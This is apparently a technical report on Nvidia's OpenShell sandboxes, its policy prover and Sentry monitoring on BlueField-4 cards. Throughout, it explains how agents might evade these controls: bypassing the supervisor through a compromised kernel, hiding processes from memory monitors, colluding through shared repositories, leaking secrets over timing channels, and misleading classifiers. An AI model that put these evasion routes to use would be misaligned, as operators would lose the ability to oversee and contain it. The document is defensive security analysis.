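For network access, an action can be described as a combination of program, host, port, method and path. Let *P* be the set of all actions that a proposed policy permits, and *C* the set that the ceiling permits. The policy passes if *P* ⊆ *C*, meaning that every action in *P* is also in *C*. To test this, the prover asks whether there is any action *a* such that

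*a* ∈ *P* and *a* ∉ *C*.

If no such action exists, the policy is within the ceiling. If one exists, the prover can give it to the reviewer as a counterexample.

This check uses Z3, an open-source solver from Microsoft Research (Watson, 2026, *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*). Z3 takes a logical formula and looks for values that make it true. It can handle text as well as numbers, so it can cover infinitely many possible paths without trying each one.

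Suppose the company's ceiling lets `gh` send GET and POST requests to `api.github.com` on port 443, for any path under `/repos/acme/`. The payroll policy passes because it uses only those two methods and all its paths begin with `/repos/acme/payroll/`.

Suppose a developer replaces the policy's three rules with the shorter preset `access: read-write`, which looks reasonable for an agent that has to do both. The new policy fails because the preset also permits PUT and PATCH and covers every path on the host. The prover could return the merge request from earlier as its counterexample: `gh` sending PUT to `/repos/acme/payroll/pulls/17/merge`. A reviewer can judge that action without knowing everything the preset includes.

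Ordinary tests could miss this kind of mistake. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a similar check, also based on Z3, for rules written in Google's Common Expression Language. Google is concerned that AI agents now write policies and may make them pass the existing tests while leaving them wrong for other inputs. Watson traces the method to earlier work at Amazon's cloud division on proving properties of the policies for servers, user permissions and storage.

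Nvidia says the prover also counts access that comes from service providers, the records an operator uses to give an agent its credentials. Attaching a new credential may also open new network destinations, which a reviewer who read only the policy file would miss.

The proof covers only the permissions that the prover can represent, which Nvidia calls "modeled permissions". An early version of the ceiling check could not handle deny rules, GraphQL operations or MCP tools, and returned "unsupported" for them. This was safer than ignoring them. For example, if a ceiling permitted everything on a host except paths under `/admin/`, a prover that ignored the exception would approve policies that permitted those paths.

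*Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that the project is adopting Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon developed, partly to make such comparisons easier. Comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with a correct yes or no. For a less restricted language, a solver might run indefinitely or give up. Raman also expects Cedar to lead to temporal policies, whose rules depend on what happened earlier. Such a rule could block all uploads once an agent has opened a salary file. The YAML format above cannot express rules of this kind.

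A successful proof does not show that the ceiling itself is sensible. CNCF TAG Security's *Formal Verification for Policy Configurations* distinguishes verification, which checks that a policy does what its writer intended, from validation, which checks whether the intention was right. If the ceiling permits agents to merge their own pull requests, the prover will approve policies that let them do so. A policy that grants everything in the ceiling also passes, even if the task needs only a tenth of that access. OpenShell's developers have considered a separate check that would compare a proposed rule with the blocked request that prompted it and suggest a narrower rule.

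The proof also doesn't show whether the supervisor enforces the policy correctly. The prover checks a mathematical version of the rules, while the supervisor has to apply them to real requests, which can be ambiguous. For example, a path may contain `%2F`, another way of writing a slash. If the supervisor treated it as ordinary text and GitHub treated it as a slash, the supervisor would check a different path from the one GitHub used. OpenShell rejects such paths by default, but a policy can allow them because some services, including the JavaScript package registry npm, need them.

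A permitted request can still have effects outside the sandbox, depending on what the remote service does with it. Many companies set up GitHub to run a project's tests whenever someone opens a pull request. If the payroll repository works this way, the agent can open a pull request and have its code run on a test machine outside the sandbox, possibly with internet access and other credentials. The proof is still correct, because every request the agent sent was within the ceiling. To close this route, the company has to restrict the test machine too.

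### Different permissions at every launch

Each sandbox has its own policy. Nvidia's *Which agent sandbox enforces individual least-privilege policies per agent* (2026) explains that a user can supply a policy file when creating a sandbox, and that other sandboxes on the same gateway don't share it. The user can therefore give the same agent different privileges each time they launch it. On Monday the programmer might start Claude Code with the payroll policy, and on Tuesday with one that only lets it read the company's public documentation.

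A sandbox's permissions end when the user deletes it, so they can't build up from one task to the next. Employees' accounts tend to gather permissions as people change projects, because few people ask to lose access. Nvidia describes the aim as permissions "scoped to the declared task", but a person or another program still has to turn the task into rules. A sandbox created without a policy file gets the default policy. If a company uses one broad file for every launch, its agents will have the same broad privileges each time.

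An operator sometimes needs to remove an agent's access before its task ends. ServiceNow, an American company whose software manages business processes, has connected its AI Passport to the architecture for this purpose. Nvidia says the integration lets a business revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds, according to Pogorelec, whose report gives no test conditions for that figure.

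Keeping credentials outside the sandbox should make fast revocation easier. If an agent held real keys, the company would have to cancel each one with the service that issued it, in case the agent had made copies. If the agent holds only placeholders, the supervisor can stop replacing them with real keys. An agent making ten requests a second, for example, could still send 50 more before a five-second revocation took effect, and Sentry is meant to act faster than that.

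### Who writes and approves the rules

A policy is a text file, so a company can store it alongside its code and require a colleague to approve each change. Nvidia recommends this, partly because it gives auditors a record of what each agent could reach and when. It makes sense for the security team to set the ceiling on what agents may do and for developers to write the policies under it, since developers know what their tasks need.

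This works less well when agents request more access mid-task. If a company ran 500 agents and each needed two new permissions a day, at three minutes per review, its staff would spend 50 hours a day on approvals. They would also often rely on the agent's explanation of why it needs access, even though OpenShell treats the agent as untrusted. The prover helps with both problems. It can separate requests that stay within the ceiling from those that exceed it, and it uses the rules, rather than the agent's explanation, to work out what a change would permit.

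A company could then automatically approve requests within the ceiling and send the others to a person. That would save the most time, but the ceiling would become the real policy, because an agent could get anything below it by asking. In August 2026, Nvidia published a prototype that uses AI to review and automatically approve requests from long-running agents. An AI reviewer could consider whether a request fits the task, which the prover can't do, but hostile text might mislead the reviewer in the same way it might mislead the agent.

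Rules that are too tight can block work the programmer meant to allow. Under the payroll policy above, an agent can't open a pull request with the usual command, `gh pr create`, because that command uses GraphQL, which the policy doesn't permit. A capable agent might work out that it can send the permitted request with `gh api` instead. It might also spend an hour trying other ways around the block, or stop and wait for someone to wake up. Developers who meet such failures every day will be tempted to switch to the `full` preset, which permits every method.

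*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in Microsoft's work on Azure SRE Agent, which helps companies keep their cloud services running. Human review made the agent safer but limited what it could do alone, while credentials that always worked let it act alone but increased the risk. Microsoft, too, solved this by moving control out of the model and into the software around it.

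The log of blocked requests shows where a policy is too tight, but an unnecessary permission causes no error and can go unnoticed until an agent misuses it. An operator can look for unnecessary permissions by comparing the policy with the requests an agent made over several runs, and remove the rules it never used. The `audit` setting can help with a new policy because it records the requests that the rules would have blocked. It also allows those requests, so it is safest to use in a test repository with a credential that gives access to nothing else.

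## How Sentry watches and stops agents from separate hardware

An agent that took over its whole machine could disable OpenShell's supervisor, which usually runs on the same machine. Sentry runs on a separate computer, a BlueField-4 card that plugs into the machine and carries its network traffic.

### What BlueField-4 contains

A BlueField-4 has most of the parts of a small server. *Data protection becomes the foremost strategic priority*, by WWT, an American company that builds data-center systems with Nvidia, lists 64 Arm processor cores, 128 GB of memory and a 512 GB solid-state drive. The card also has a network adapter that carries up to 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) and circuits that speed up encryption. The previous card, BlueField-3, had 16 cores of an older design, and Nvidia says BlueField-4 has up to six times its computing performance. Sentry needs that computing power because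 decrypting and inspecting traffic takes far more processing than forwarding it.

The card runs its own operating system and appears to the host as a set of ordinary devices, such as a network adapter and a disk. A program with root privileges on the host can send data to those devices, but it has no account on the card and can't read the card's files or stop its processes. Administrators can manage the card without going through the host because it has a separate management controller and network port, according to Nvidia's BlueField-4 datasheet.

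The datasheet also lists secure boot, which protects the card's software from tampering. When the card starts, code built into the chip checks the digital signature on the first program before running it. That program checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. If any signature is invalid, startup stops.

Attestation lets an operator check the result from another machine. The operator's software sends the card a random number. The card returns that number and fingerprints of the firmware it loaded, signed with a private key that stays inside the chip. The operator then compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signed response. Attestation shows which software the card started with, but not whether that software has flaws.

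How well the card is protected from the host also depends on its mode. Nvidia's BlueField documentation describes three modes. In NIC mode, the card's cores are inactive and it works as a plain network adapter, so it couldn't run Sentry. DPU mode, the default for cards sold as DPUs, activates the cores but treats the host as trusted. Zero Trust mode activates the cores and restricts the host. According to Nvidia's setup instructions, the host can then no longer freely rewrite the card's firmware, for example, or use RShim, a channel that would otherwise let it reach the card's console and install a new operating system.

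In the default mode, an agent with root on the host might therefore be able to access the card. Secure boot should still reject unsigned software, but the agent could perhaps install a genuine Nvidia system without Sentry. Nvidia describes Sentry as "host-isolated", so it presumably expects operators to use Zero Trust mode. A careful operator would check the mode on every card.

### Why the card sits between the agent and the model

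In the reference architecture, the harness runs on a Vera machine and the model runs somewhere else. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*, by Nvidia (2026), describes placing the BlueField-4 on the agent machine's only path to the model. An agent needs the model for every new step, so Sentry can stop the agent by blocking that path. Programs the agent has already started may keep running, but the model can no longer direct them.

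This position also lets Sentry inspect actions that don't use the network. Suppose the model sends the payroll agent's harness a tool call to delete a local folder of old payslips. A firewall would not detect the deletion, because it sends no data anywhere. But the tool call has to pass from the model through the card before the harness can carry it out, so Sentry could withhold it.

This works best when the tool call shows what it will do. `rm -r payslips` is clear, but the effect of `python3 cleanup.py` depends on what's in the script. If the model wrote the script, its contents passed through the card earlier, and Sentry would have to connect them to the command. Requests to the model are less reliable evidence, because the harness assembles the record of the task on the host, and an agent that had taken over the harness could leave things out.

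Whether the card is the "only path" depends on how the operator has wired and configured the machine. A second network card would create another path, and a model small enough to run on the agent's own machine wouldn't need one. Two agents on the same machine might also exchange data without sending it through the card.

In Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, an Nvidia design called BlueField Astra extends the card's control to the machine's other network adapters. Nvidia says this lets the card set the rules for all network traffic to and from the machine, and that the host's operating system can't change the settings. The data still travels through the other adapters, so Sentry does not decrypt and read all of it. WWT notes that two kinds of traffic don't cross the BlueField-4: data that GPUs exchange over NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs in a rack, and data on InfiniBand, a fast network for training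 models. Both mostly concern machines that run or train models, so this matters less for an ordinary agent on a Vera machine.

### DOCA Tower reads the traffic

Sentry is built on DOCA, Nvidia's software platform for BlueField. A gateway called DOCA Tower handles agents' traffic and inspects it in both directions. Tower is based on Envoy, an open-source proxy that many companies use to direct traffic between their services. It is a transparent proxy, so programs on the host need no special settings to use it.

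An AI-generated summary above Nvidia's post adds that Tower decrypts the traffic and checks requests against rules for Open Policy Agent. One step of the payroll agent's work would then go roughly as follows:

1. The harness sends the record of the task to `inference.local`. The supervisor adds the model provider's key and forwards the request.
2. The request reaches the BlueField-4, where Tower decrypts it.
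3. Tower checks the request against its rules, such as which models this agent may use.
4. If the request passes, Tower encrypts it again and sends it to the model.
5. The model's response comes back through Tower, which can inspect the next tool call before the harness receives it.

Tower decrypts requests the same way the supervisor does, so the supervisor must trust a certificate from Tower, and software that accepts only the provider's own certificate won't connect.

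Open Policy Agent is an open-source program that evaluates written rules. The "agent" in its name does not refer to an AI agent. Another program sends it structured data about a request, and it returns a decision. Because the rules are separate from the program that enforces them, a security team can change them without modifying Tower.

Some of Tower's rules will overlap with the supervisor's. If a team copies the same list of permitted destinations into both, Tower will repeat any mistake in the list. Tower helps most when the list is right but the agent has bypassed the supervisor.

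### DOCA Argus reads the host's memory

Sentry can't tell from traffic alone which program sent it, because an agent could replace its harness with its own program that sends normal-looking requests. Sentry checks for this with DOCA Argus, which reads the host's memory over PCIe, the connection between the card and the host. Argus uses direct memory access, so its reads don't go through the host's processor.

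Raw memory is just a long series of numbers, so Argus first has to make sense of it. Nvidia's earlier post on DOCA security explains how:

1. Argus identifies which version of the Linux kernel the host is running.
2. It selects a memory map for that version. The kernel keeps a record of every running process, and the map shows where to find the records and how their contents are laid out.
3. It reads only the pieces of memory it needs.
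4. It works out which processes are running, which libraries and files they are using, which network connections they have open and which container they belong to.
5. A policy engine discards irrelevant activity and sorts the rest into events, which give background information, and alerts, which need investigation or a response.

The operator doesn't install anything on the host, so the agent has no monitoring program to find and switch off. Argus can examine containers, virtual machines and programs that run directly on the host.

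Argus checks programs and libraries with SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one byte of the file changes. If the fingerprint of the payroll agent's harness no longer matches the one on the approved list, the harness has changed. Argus also looks at the commands that started each program, the files each process opens and the connections it makes.

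Companies often run many containers from the same image, the packaged copy of a program and everything it needs, and those containers should all behave alike. Argus builds a profile of their behavior and reports departures from it. This suits agents less well than programs that serve a model, which do the same few things all day. Nvidia's examples of suspicious behavior include running the `bash` shell, which a coding agent does all the time. Agents also write new scripts, whose fingerprints can't be on a list made in advance. As with the supervisor's check on the calling program, an approved interpreter can run any of these scripts.

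Nvidia calls the host's memory "the authoritative source of truth for system activity" and says detection still works if the operating system is compromised. The first claim holds only while the kernel is intact, because an agent that controlled the kernel could alter the records Argus reads, though not Argus itself. Rootkits, a type of malware, have long hidden processes by removing them from the kernel's list while leaving them running. Argus might catch this by comparing several records, since a hidden process still needs processor time, but its evidence would be less reliable.

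Argus may also miss programs that run only briefly. If it reads a given record once every 50 milliseconds, a program that runs for 10 milliseconds could start and finish between readings. Nvidia says in its post that Argus monitors "continuously" but doesn't give an interval.

### Matching traffic to the software behind it

Sentry then combines the two sources. According to the same AI-generated summary, it compares network traffic with the container's fingerprint, the integrity of its processes and an approved software bill of materials, which is a list of every component that the container should contain. A rule could look something like this, with field names invented for illustration:

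```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.destination == "models.acme.example"
    input.container_hash == data.approved.payroll_agent
}
```

The rule allows a request only if it goes to the company's approved model and comes from an unmodified copy of the payroll agent's container. An agent that stole the model provider's key and used it from another container would fail the second test, even though its request would look the same on the network.

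The approved software list is harder to apply to agents. For example, the payroll agent may install a spreadsheet-reading package that isn't on the list. The operator can block unlisted packages, which stops some useful work, or approve a larger set in advance, which gives a hostile agent more software to use.

### Fixed rules and classifiers

All of Sentry is out-of-band in the sense that it runs on separate hardware. Tower sits in the traffic path, so it can stop a request before it has any effect. Argus sits outside that path and detects events only after they happen.

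| Part | What it examines | In the traffic path? | How it decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DOCA Tower | Requests and responses | Yes | Fixed rules |
| DOCA Argus | The host's memory | No | Fingerprint comparisons and behavior profiles |
| Classifier models | The content of agents' communications | Either | An AI model's judgment |
| DOCA Flow | Network packets | Yes | Fixed rules |

The classifiers are AI models that look for behavioral drift, such as a payroll agent that starts asking about the company's network passwords. A classifier placed in the path of the traffic can block a harmful request, but every request must wait to be checked. Checking a copy of the traffic instead avoids the delay, but a harmful request may reach its destination before the classifier detects it.

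A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and if the rule is bad, a person can read it and correct it. A classifier can miss harmful requests or flag harmless ones, and false alarms become a problem when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 agents each make 1,000 model calls a day, and ten of those million calls are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If every alarm led to a quarantine, the average agent would lose its connection about once a day, and one harmful call would still get through.

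These rates are invented, and a company would have to measure the real ones on its own agents. The example suggests reserving automatic quarantine for broken rules and changed fingerprints, and sending a classifier's less certain alarms to a person or a slower check. Hostile text could also mislead a classifier, as it could an AI that reviews permissions. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, a classifier on the card has to judge the agent from its tool calls and visible text.

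### Quarantine and records

Sentry can enforce its decisions in the card's hardware. WWT describes two methods: DOCA Flow can program a switch inside the BlueField-4 to stop the agent's network traffic, and DOCA Vault, a related service, can block access to files.

Vault protects files on storage that the host reaches through the BlueField-4 card. The card presents this storage to the host as a local drive, so each request to open, read or write a file passes through the card. Vault uses information from Argus to identify the process that made the request, and checks whether that process may perform that action on that file. It can stop a payroll agent from opening another department's files even if the agent has root on the host. It can't protect files on drives that the host reaches another way.

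Neither method ends a program on the host, so a script the agent has already started could keep deleting local files. Someone still has to end the sandbox through OpenShell.

Sentry also has to cut off the right agent. Under OpenShell, an agent's traffic leaves the host through its supervisor. If each sandbox has its own supervisor, Sentry can stop an agent by blocking its supervisor's connections. If several sandboxes share a supervisor, Sentry needs another way to tell their traffic apart, or it may cut off agents that did nothing wrong.

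The card also keeps tamper-evident records for later investigations. "Tamper-evident" means that an investigator can detect a change, even if the system couldn't prevent it. A common method is to include in each record's fingerprint the fingerprint of the record before it:

*hₙ* = SHA-256(*hₙ₋₁* + *rₙ*)

Here *rₙ* is the new record, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint and the plus sign means joining the two. Changing an old record changes every later fingerprint, so a copy of the latest fingerprint, stored elsewhere, is enough to reveal the change.

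Such records would help after escapes like the recent ones, but the card can't keep everything for long. If the machine's agents sent 100 model requests a second, averaging 400 KB each, storing them in full would fill the 512 GB drive in about three and a half hours. Argus can send its findings to a company's existing security systems through standard tools, which also preserves the findings if the card fails.

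### Who can read the decrypted traffic

To inspect agents' traffic, the card has to hold it in readable form, including any salaries the payroll agent has read. The supervisor adds the model provider's real key before the request reaches the card, so the key is presumably readable in Tower as well as in the supervisor.

Nvidia says Argus protects privacy because it extracts only operational and security information, not personal data. That claim doesn't cover Tower, which has to read whole messages. The claim is also hard to guarantee for Argus, because it examines file access and the commands that start programs, which can reveal personal data. For example, the filename in `payslips/maria-lopez.pdf` reveals a name even if Argus never opens the file.

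A company's security staff would normally control the card in its own data center, but in a rented one the cloud provider might control it. Nvidia says cloud companies already run their own control software on BlueField cards to manage customers' network traffic. A customer would need to know who administers Tower, who holds the certificate that lets it decrypt traffic, and how long it stores that traffic. A cloud provider that controlled all three could read the customer's conversations with an outside model company.

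The card is also a more valuable target than a single supervisor, because it can read the host's memory, decrypt its traffic and cut off its network. Tower processes data from untrusted agents and web servers, and attackers usually look for flaws in code that does this. An attacker could also take over the card with stolen administrator passwords, and secure boot would not prevent this because the card would still be running genuine software. An operator can limit the damage by giving each card its own certificate and decrypting only the traffic that needs inspection.

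Sentry may also conflict with Confidential Computing, which Nvidia's product page lists alongside it. Confidential Computing runs programs in protected areas of hardware, which usually encrypt a program's memory so that the rest of the machine can't read it. Argus reads memory from outside, so it could presumably read little of a protected program's data. A company that wanted to use both would have to decide which programs to protect this way and which to leave readable by Argus.

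### How fast is a quarantine?

The October press release, as reprinted by Gibson, says that if an agent tries to leave its software boundary, Sentry "quarantines and stops it in milliseconds". This seems to measure the time from the agent's attempt. Nvidia's product page says that Sentry can "respond to detected threats" in milliseconds, and an AI-generated summary in Nvidia's technical post of 21 October includes a similar condition. These descriptions suggest that the time is measured only from when Sentry detects a threat.

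The difference matters because the agent stays connected until the quarantine takes effect. The time it has is

*T* = *T*(detect) + *T*(decide) + *T*(enforce).

Changing a rule in the card's switch could plausibly take milliseconds, so the claim is believable for the last term. Nvidia gives no exact figure or test conditions for it.

Tower holds a request while checking it, so a request that breaks one of its rules never leaves, and detection adds almost no delay. Detection takes longer when it depends on Argus or on a classifier that works on a copy of the traffic. The response can take much longer if the alarm goes to another system first. *Vera BlueField-4 STX*, a technical note on Nvidia's related storage product, says that the card can either deny a request itself or notify an external security system, which then acts. If that system waits for a person, the delay could be minutes.

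A 1 Gb/s connection carries 125 megabytes per second, or 125 kilobytes per millisecond. A full 800 Gb/s link carries 100 megabytes per millisecond.

| Time before the connection closes | Data sent at 1 Gb/s | Data sent at 800 Gb/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 millisecond | 125 KB | 100 MB |
| 1 second | 125 MB | 100 GB |
| 5 minutes | 37.5 GB | 30 TB |

One agent would rarely get a whole 800 Gb/s link to itself, and OpenShell's policy should already limit where the agent can send data. But even the smallest figure in the table is enough for a serious leak. A password or private key takes up a few kilobytes at most, and at 200 bytes per employee, 125 kilobytes would hold the names and salaries of 625 people. A single short request can also merge a pull request or delete a database. Even a fast quarantine can only prevent later actions, so preventing the first one requires a check in the traffic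 path.

In a May release on its Vera BlueField-4 STX storage design, Nvidia (2026) also claimed that DOCA detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than "existing agentless runtime solutions", meaning tools that don't install software on the machine they watch. The release doesn't name those tools or give their detection times. A thousandfold improvement would cut an hour to 3.6 seconds, or ten seconds to ten milliseconds, so the claim can't supply the missing term in the formula.

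### Up to 20% more agents

Nvidia says that Sentry on BlueField-4 "boosts agent capacity by up to 20%". Security software usually takes capacity away from other work, so the gain must come from moving work off the host's processor. According to Nvidia, BlueField-4 takes over networking, storage, security, telemetry (the collection of monitoring data) and the services that manage the machine. The host's cores then have more time for harnesses and tools. Moving this work should also reduce interruptions, which can slow a tool down even when the processor has time to spare.

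The press release gives no baseline, but it is possible to work out what the figure requires. If infrastructure work takes up a share *f* of the host's processor time, moving all of it to the card increases the capacity for agents by

*f* / (1 − *f*).

A 20% gain requires *f* to be one-sixth, which is about 15 of the 88 cores on a Vera CPU. A cloud machine that encrypts its traffic, uses networked storage and runs several monitoring programs might do that much work. A company that runs little of this on the host would gain less, and would gain almost nothing if its agents ran out of memory before processor time.

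The 20% figure also leaves out the cost of the BlueField-4 card, which adds 64 cores that the customer has to buy and power. Whether that is cheaper than buying more Vera CPUs depends on prices.

Other companies make similar claims about offloading. TrendAI's *Driving Security at the Speed of AI Agents with NVIDIA DOCA* describes running the security company's threat detection on BlueField with "zero overhead on the host CPU". That is consistent with the design, because the card's own cores do the analysis. The card's reads still use some of the host's memory bandwidth, though probably not much.

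### Faster classifiers on Groq 3 LPX

A classifier in the traffic path has to be fast because the agent waits for it at every step. If each classification took 400 milliseconds, the agent would wait nearly seven minutes during a task with 1,000 model calls. In its December announcement, Nvidia addresses this delay with Groq 3 LPX, a rack of chips that it sells alongside its GPUs.

The chips speed up text generation. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA GTC 2026*, they use SRAM, a very fast memory, while Rubin GPUs use HBM4, which holds more data but is slower. A model has to read its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for each piece of text it generates, so faster memory lets it generate text sooner. A classifier that reasons about a request before giving its verdict should benefit most. One that reads a long record and returns a single word would probably benefit less, because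 it spends most of its time reading.

Nvidia reports a speedup of up to 20 times over "existing systems" for security models. The figure comes from CrowdStrike, Cisco, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and TrendAI. The existing systems are unnamed and could be anything from ordinary CPUs to recent GPUs. The speedup could mean a shorter wait for each verdict or more verdicts per second, but only a shorter wait would help an agent that has stopped until it gets a verdict.

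If the wait did fall by a factor of 20, the verdict in the example would take 20 milliseconds, and the whole task would spend 20 seconds waiting instead of seven minutes. But the card would still take as long as before to decrypt the request, send it to the LPX rack and receive the answer. If those steps took another 20 milliseconds, the total delay would fall from 420 milliseconds to 40, roughly a tenfold improvement. A company could also use the faster hardware to run a larger classifier in the same time as before, and the larger classifier might make fewer errors.

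## What the protections guarantee and where they stop

Every control depends on some other part working correctly. File rules, for example, need an intact kernel, and network rules need an intact supervisor. In its June documentation, Nvidia lists four threats that OpenShell counters: an agent might upload internal files, steal credentials, send data to unapproved model providers or gain extra privileges. All four involve an agent misbehaving inside a working sandbox. A buyer also has to consider attacks on OpenShell itself and harm that an agent does with authorized access.

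### Nine threats

A "compromised" part is one that an attacker controls. The attacker may be the agent itself.

| Threat | What acts against it | What that depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile code in the sandbox | Kernel limits and the supervisor's network checks | The kernel has no flaw that the code can exploit |
| Compromised host kernel | Sentry | All outside traffic crosses the card, and the host can't reconfigure the card |
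| Compromised supervisor | Sentry's own traffic rules | The rules are strict enough to block requests that carry valid keys |
| Credential theft | Placeholders in the sandbox, real keys in the supervisor | The supervisor is intact, and outside services don't send the keys back |
| Misuse of a permitted service | Rules on requests, classifiers and the service's own checks | Harmful requests look different from useful ones |
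| Agents coordinating through permitted services | Policies that keep agents apart | Somebody reviews the agents' permissions together |
| Hidden channels | Separate machines and limits on traffic, which help only partly | The agent has few secrets worth leaking |
| Careless policy | The policy prover and human review | The organization's ceiling is sensible |
| Compromised DPU or administrator | Secure boot, attestation and separate administrator accounts | Nvidia's chip and signing keys are sound, and no single account controls everything |

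### Attacks on the machine

Hostile code is the threat OpenShell handles best. If the payroll agent installs a package that contains malware, the malware runs under the same limits as the agent. It can still ruin anything the agent is allowed to change, including its copy of the payroll code, so the company needs a clean copy elsewhere.

Code that takes over the kernel escapes the file and process limits. In a microVM, the supervisor still checks the agent's network requests. Under Docker or Podman, the agent and the supervisor share a kernel, so the network rules fail too, leaving Sentry as the only remaining protection.

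Nvidia writes in a post about BlueField that monitoring and enforcement on the card "operate even if the host or workloads become compromised", and that attackers can't tamper with the card's policies or bypass them. The claim about tampering is plausible because the card is separate hardware, as long as it runs in Zero Trust mode. For the claim about bypassing to hold, the machine must also have no other network path.

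Even if both claims hold, the card can't protect everything on the host. An attacker who controls the kernel can read the memory of ordinary containers and delete local files without sending anything through the card. This is probably why Nvidia still calls software boundaries "essential" in its post on Sentry.

An attacker who compromised the supervisor could use the real keys it holds to make requests that the policy forbids. The attacker could also stop the logging, though the gateway would still have the earlier entries. Sentry's gateway, Tower, would still apply its own rules, but the attacker's requests would come from an approved program and carry valid keys, so only strict rules would block them.

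The supervisor continually reads requests from untrusted agents, which gives an attacker many chances to find a flaw in it. Operators therefore have to install updates promptly. Version 0.1.7, dated 3 November, updated vulnerable code libraries that OpenShell relies on, according to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, an entry in an online directory of security tools.

As long as the supervisor is intact, placeholders keep keys away from the agent unless an outside service returns a key in its response. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that this may happen by accident, for instance when the service repeats the headers of the request. They suggest two remedies, both of which the outside service must support. Token binding ties a key to one holder, so a copy is useless to anyone else. With public-key credentials, the supervisor signs each request with a private key and never sends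 the key.

### Harm within the rules

Misuse of a permitted service is much harder to prevent. The payroll agent is allowed to open pull requests, and no rule about methods and paths can distinguish one that fixes the overtime calculation from one that quietly raises somebody's pay, because both use the same method and path. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorized services from their own system's guarantees.

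Nvidia says Sentry validates that an agent operates according to its "designed intent". Tower's rules and the fingerprints from Argus, Sentry's memory monitor, show which program sent a request and where it went, but they can't establish that the agent is following that intent. A classifier can judge whether the request fits the task, but it will sometimes be wrong. For the payroll code, better protection comes from the colleague who reviews the pull request and from GitHub settings that block merging without a review.

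Several agents can also do together what none of them may do alone. Let *W*(A) be everything that agent A may write to, and *R*(B) everything that agent B may read. A can send messages to B whenever the two sets overlap:

*W*(A) ∩ *R*(B) ≠ ∅.

If 100 agents are allowed to read and comment on the same repository, all 4,950 pairs can communicate in both directions through it, even though each agent has its own sandbox.

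Suppose the payroll agent is allowed to read salaries and write to a shared repository, while a documentation agent is allowed to read that repository and publish pages on the company's website. Together they could publish salaries, though neither could do so by itself, and the documentation agent might not identify the data as salaries. The policy prover checks one policy at a time, so it would approve both if each stayed within the ceiling.

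A company can reduce this risk by giving agents with sensitive data their own repositories and message channels. It can also examine the agents' logs together. Sentry's records would help, but each card covers only its own machine, so someone has to combine them.

Another approach is information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and checks them when the data moves. For example, a salary file and any text derived from it would carry a "confidential" label, and the system would refuse to publish text with that label. Abdollahi and colleagues describe this research as complementary to sandboxing, since it can block a leak through a tool call that the policy permits. The software must track labels through everything the agent does, which is difficult when a language model has read and rewritten the data.

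Hidden channels carry information through something not meant for communication, such as the timing or size of permitted requests. A supervisor that checks each request separately would allow all of these requests. These channels are usually slow. If an agent could hide one bit in each request and sent ten requests a second, a 256-bit key would take 26 seconds to leak, but a one-gigabyte database would take about 25 years. Placeholders are therefore a good defense here too, because they keep the most valuable small secrets out of the sandbox. Running sensitive agents on separate machines also helps, since programs that share a processor can signal to each other by slowing it down.

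### Failures by people and by the card

The prover can show that a policy stays within its ceiling, but it can't detect that the ceiling itself was set carelessly. Nvidia's Secure Agent Workspace design, the deployment guide that accompanies the architecture, adds signed policies. A signature shows who approved a policy and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the person who signed it understood what the policy allows.

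An administrator can undo most of the protections. Whoever controls OpenShell's gateway can write policies, hand out credentials and delete sandboxes. The June documentation's instructions for running the gateway in a container give it access to Docker's control socket, so an intruder who took over such a gateway could control every container on the host. Agent Security Index reports that version 0.1.6, from 27 October, prevented gateways from starting unless the operator has configured user authentication. That was six days after the Berlin announcement, so anyone who installed OpenShell around the launch should check that user authentication is configured.

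No other part of the architecture checks the BlueField-4 card, and secure boot doesn't stop an intruder who has a stolen password. Giving the card and the gateway different administrators would prevent one stolen account from disabling both. A copy of the logs on a system that neither administrator controls would help investigators after a break-in.

### Which layers each deployment has

OpenShell works without a BlueField-4 card, but Sentry requires one, so customers need the card only if they want Sentry's protections. This follows from Nvidia's product page for OpenShell, which lists local, cloud, on-premises and air-gapped environments (those with no connection to outside networks) and describes Sentry and BlueField-4 as parts of a larger platform.

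According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia said at the chip conference Hot Chips in August that it designs a BlueField into every Vera Rubin system, so buyers get one automatically. For other servers, Nvidia's datasheet lists a BlueField-4 version in the standard PCIe card format.

| Deployment | OpenShell | Sentry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vera Rubin systems with BlueField-4 | Yes | Yes, if the operator runs it |
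| Other Linux and Kubernetes servers | Yes | Only with a BlueField-4 card that Sentry supports in that server |
| Public clouds | Yes | Only if the provider has the card and offers Sentry |
| Windows with Microsoft Execution Containers | In development | Unclear |
| DGX Spark, RTX Spark and DGX Station | Yes | Probably not |

On Vera Rubin systems, the operator still has to place the agents on Vera machines whose only path to the model runs through a BlueField-4. Nvidia says that separate ConnectX-9 network adapters carry customers' traffic in the NVL72 racks that run the models, and that the BlueField-4 controls those adapters' settings. But if a customer ran agents directly on those racks, the agents' traffic might take a path that Tower doesn't inspect.

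Companies with ordinary Linux servers can start without OpenShell. The AI-generated summary of Nvidia's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a deployment in two phases. In the first, each employee gets a virtual machine for agents. The machine blocks outbound connections by default, and a person must approve every action that changes something. The second phase adds OpenShell's sandboxes, signed policies and credential handling. A company that stopped after the first phase would have none of OpenShell's checks on individual requests.

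Nvidia's *Red Hat OpenShift Virtualization Reference Implementation* applies this design to Red Hat's Kubernetes platform, also with one virtual machine per user. An agent that broke out of its sandbox could therefore reach the same employee's other agents, but would need a further flaw to reach a colleague's. Separation is weaker within each machine. Nvidia's *Reference Architecture* notes that the agent, its tools and its working environment share one virtual machine, and mentions a future version that would keep only the tools there and run the agent elsewhere.

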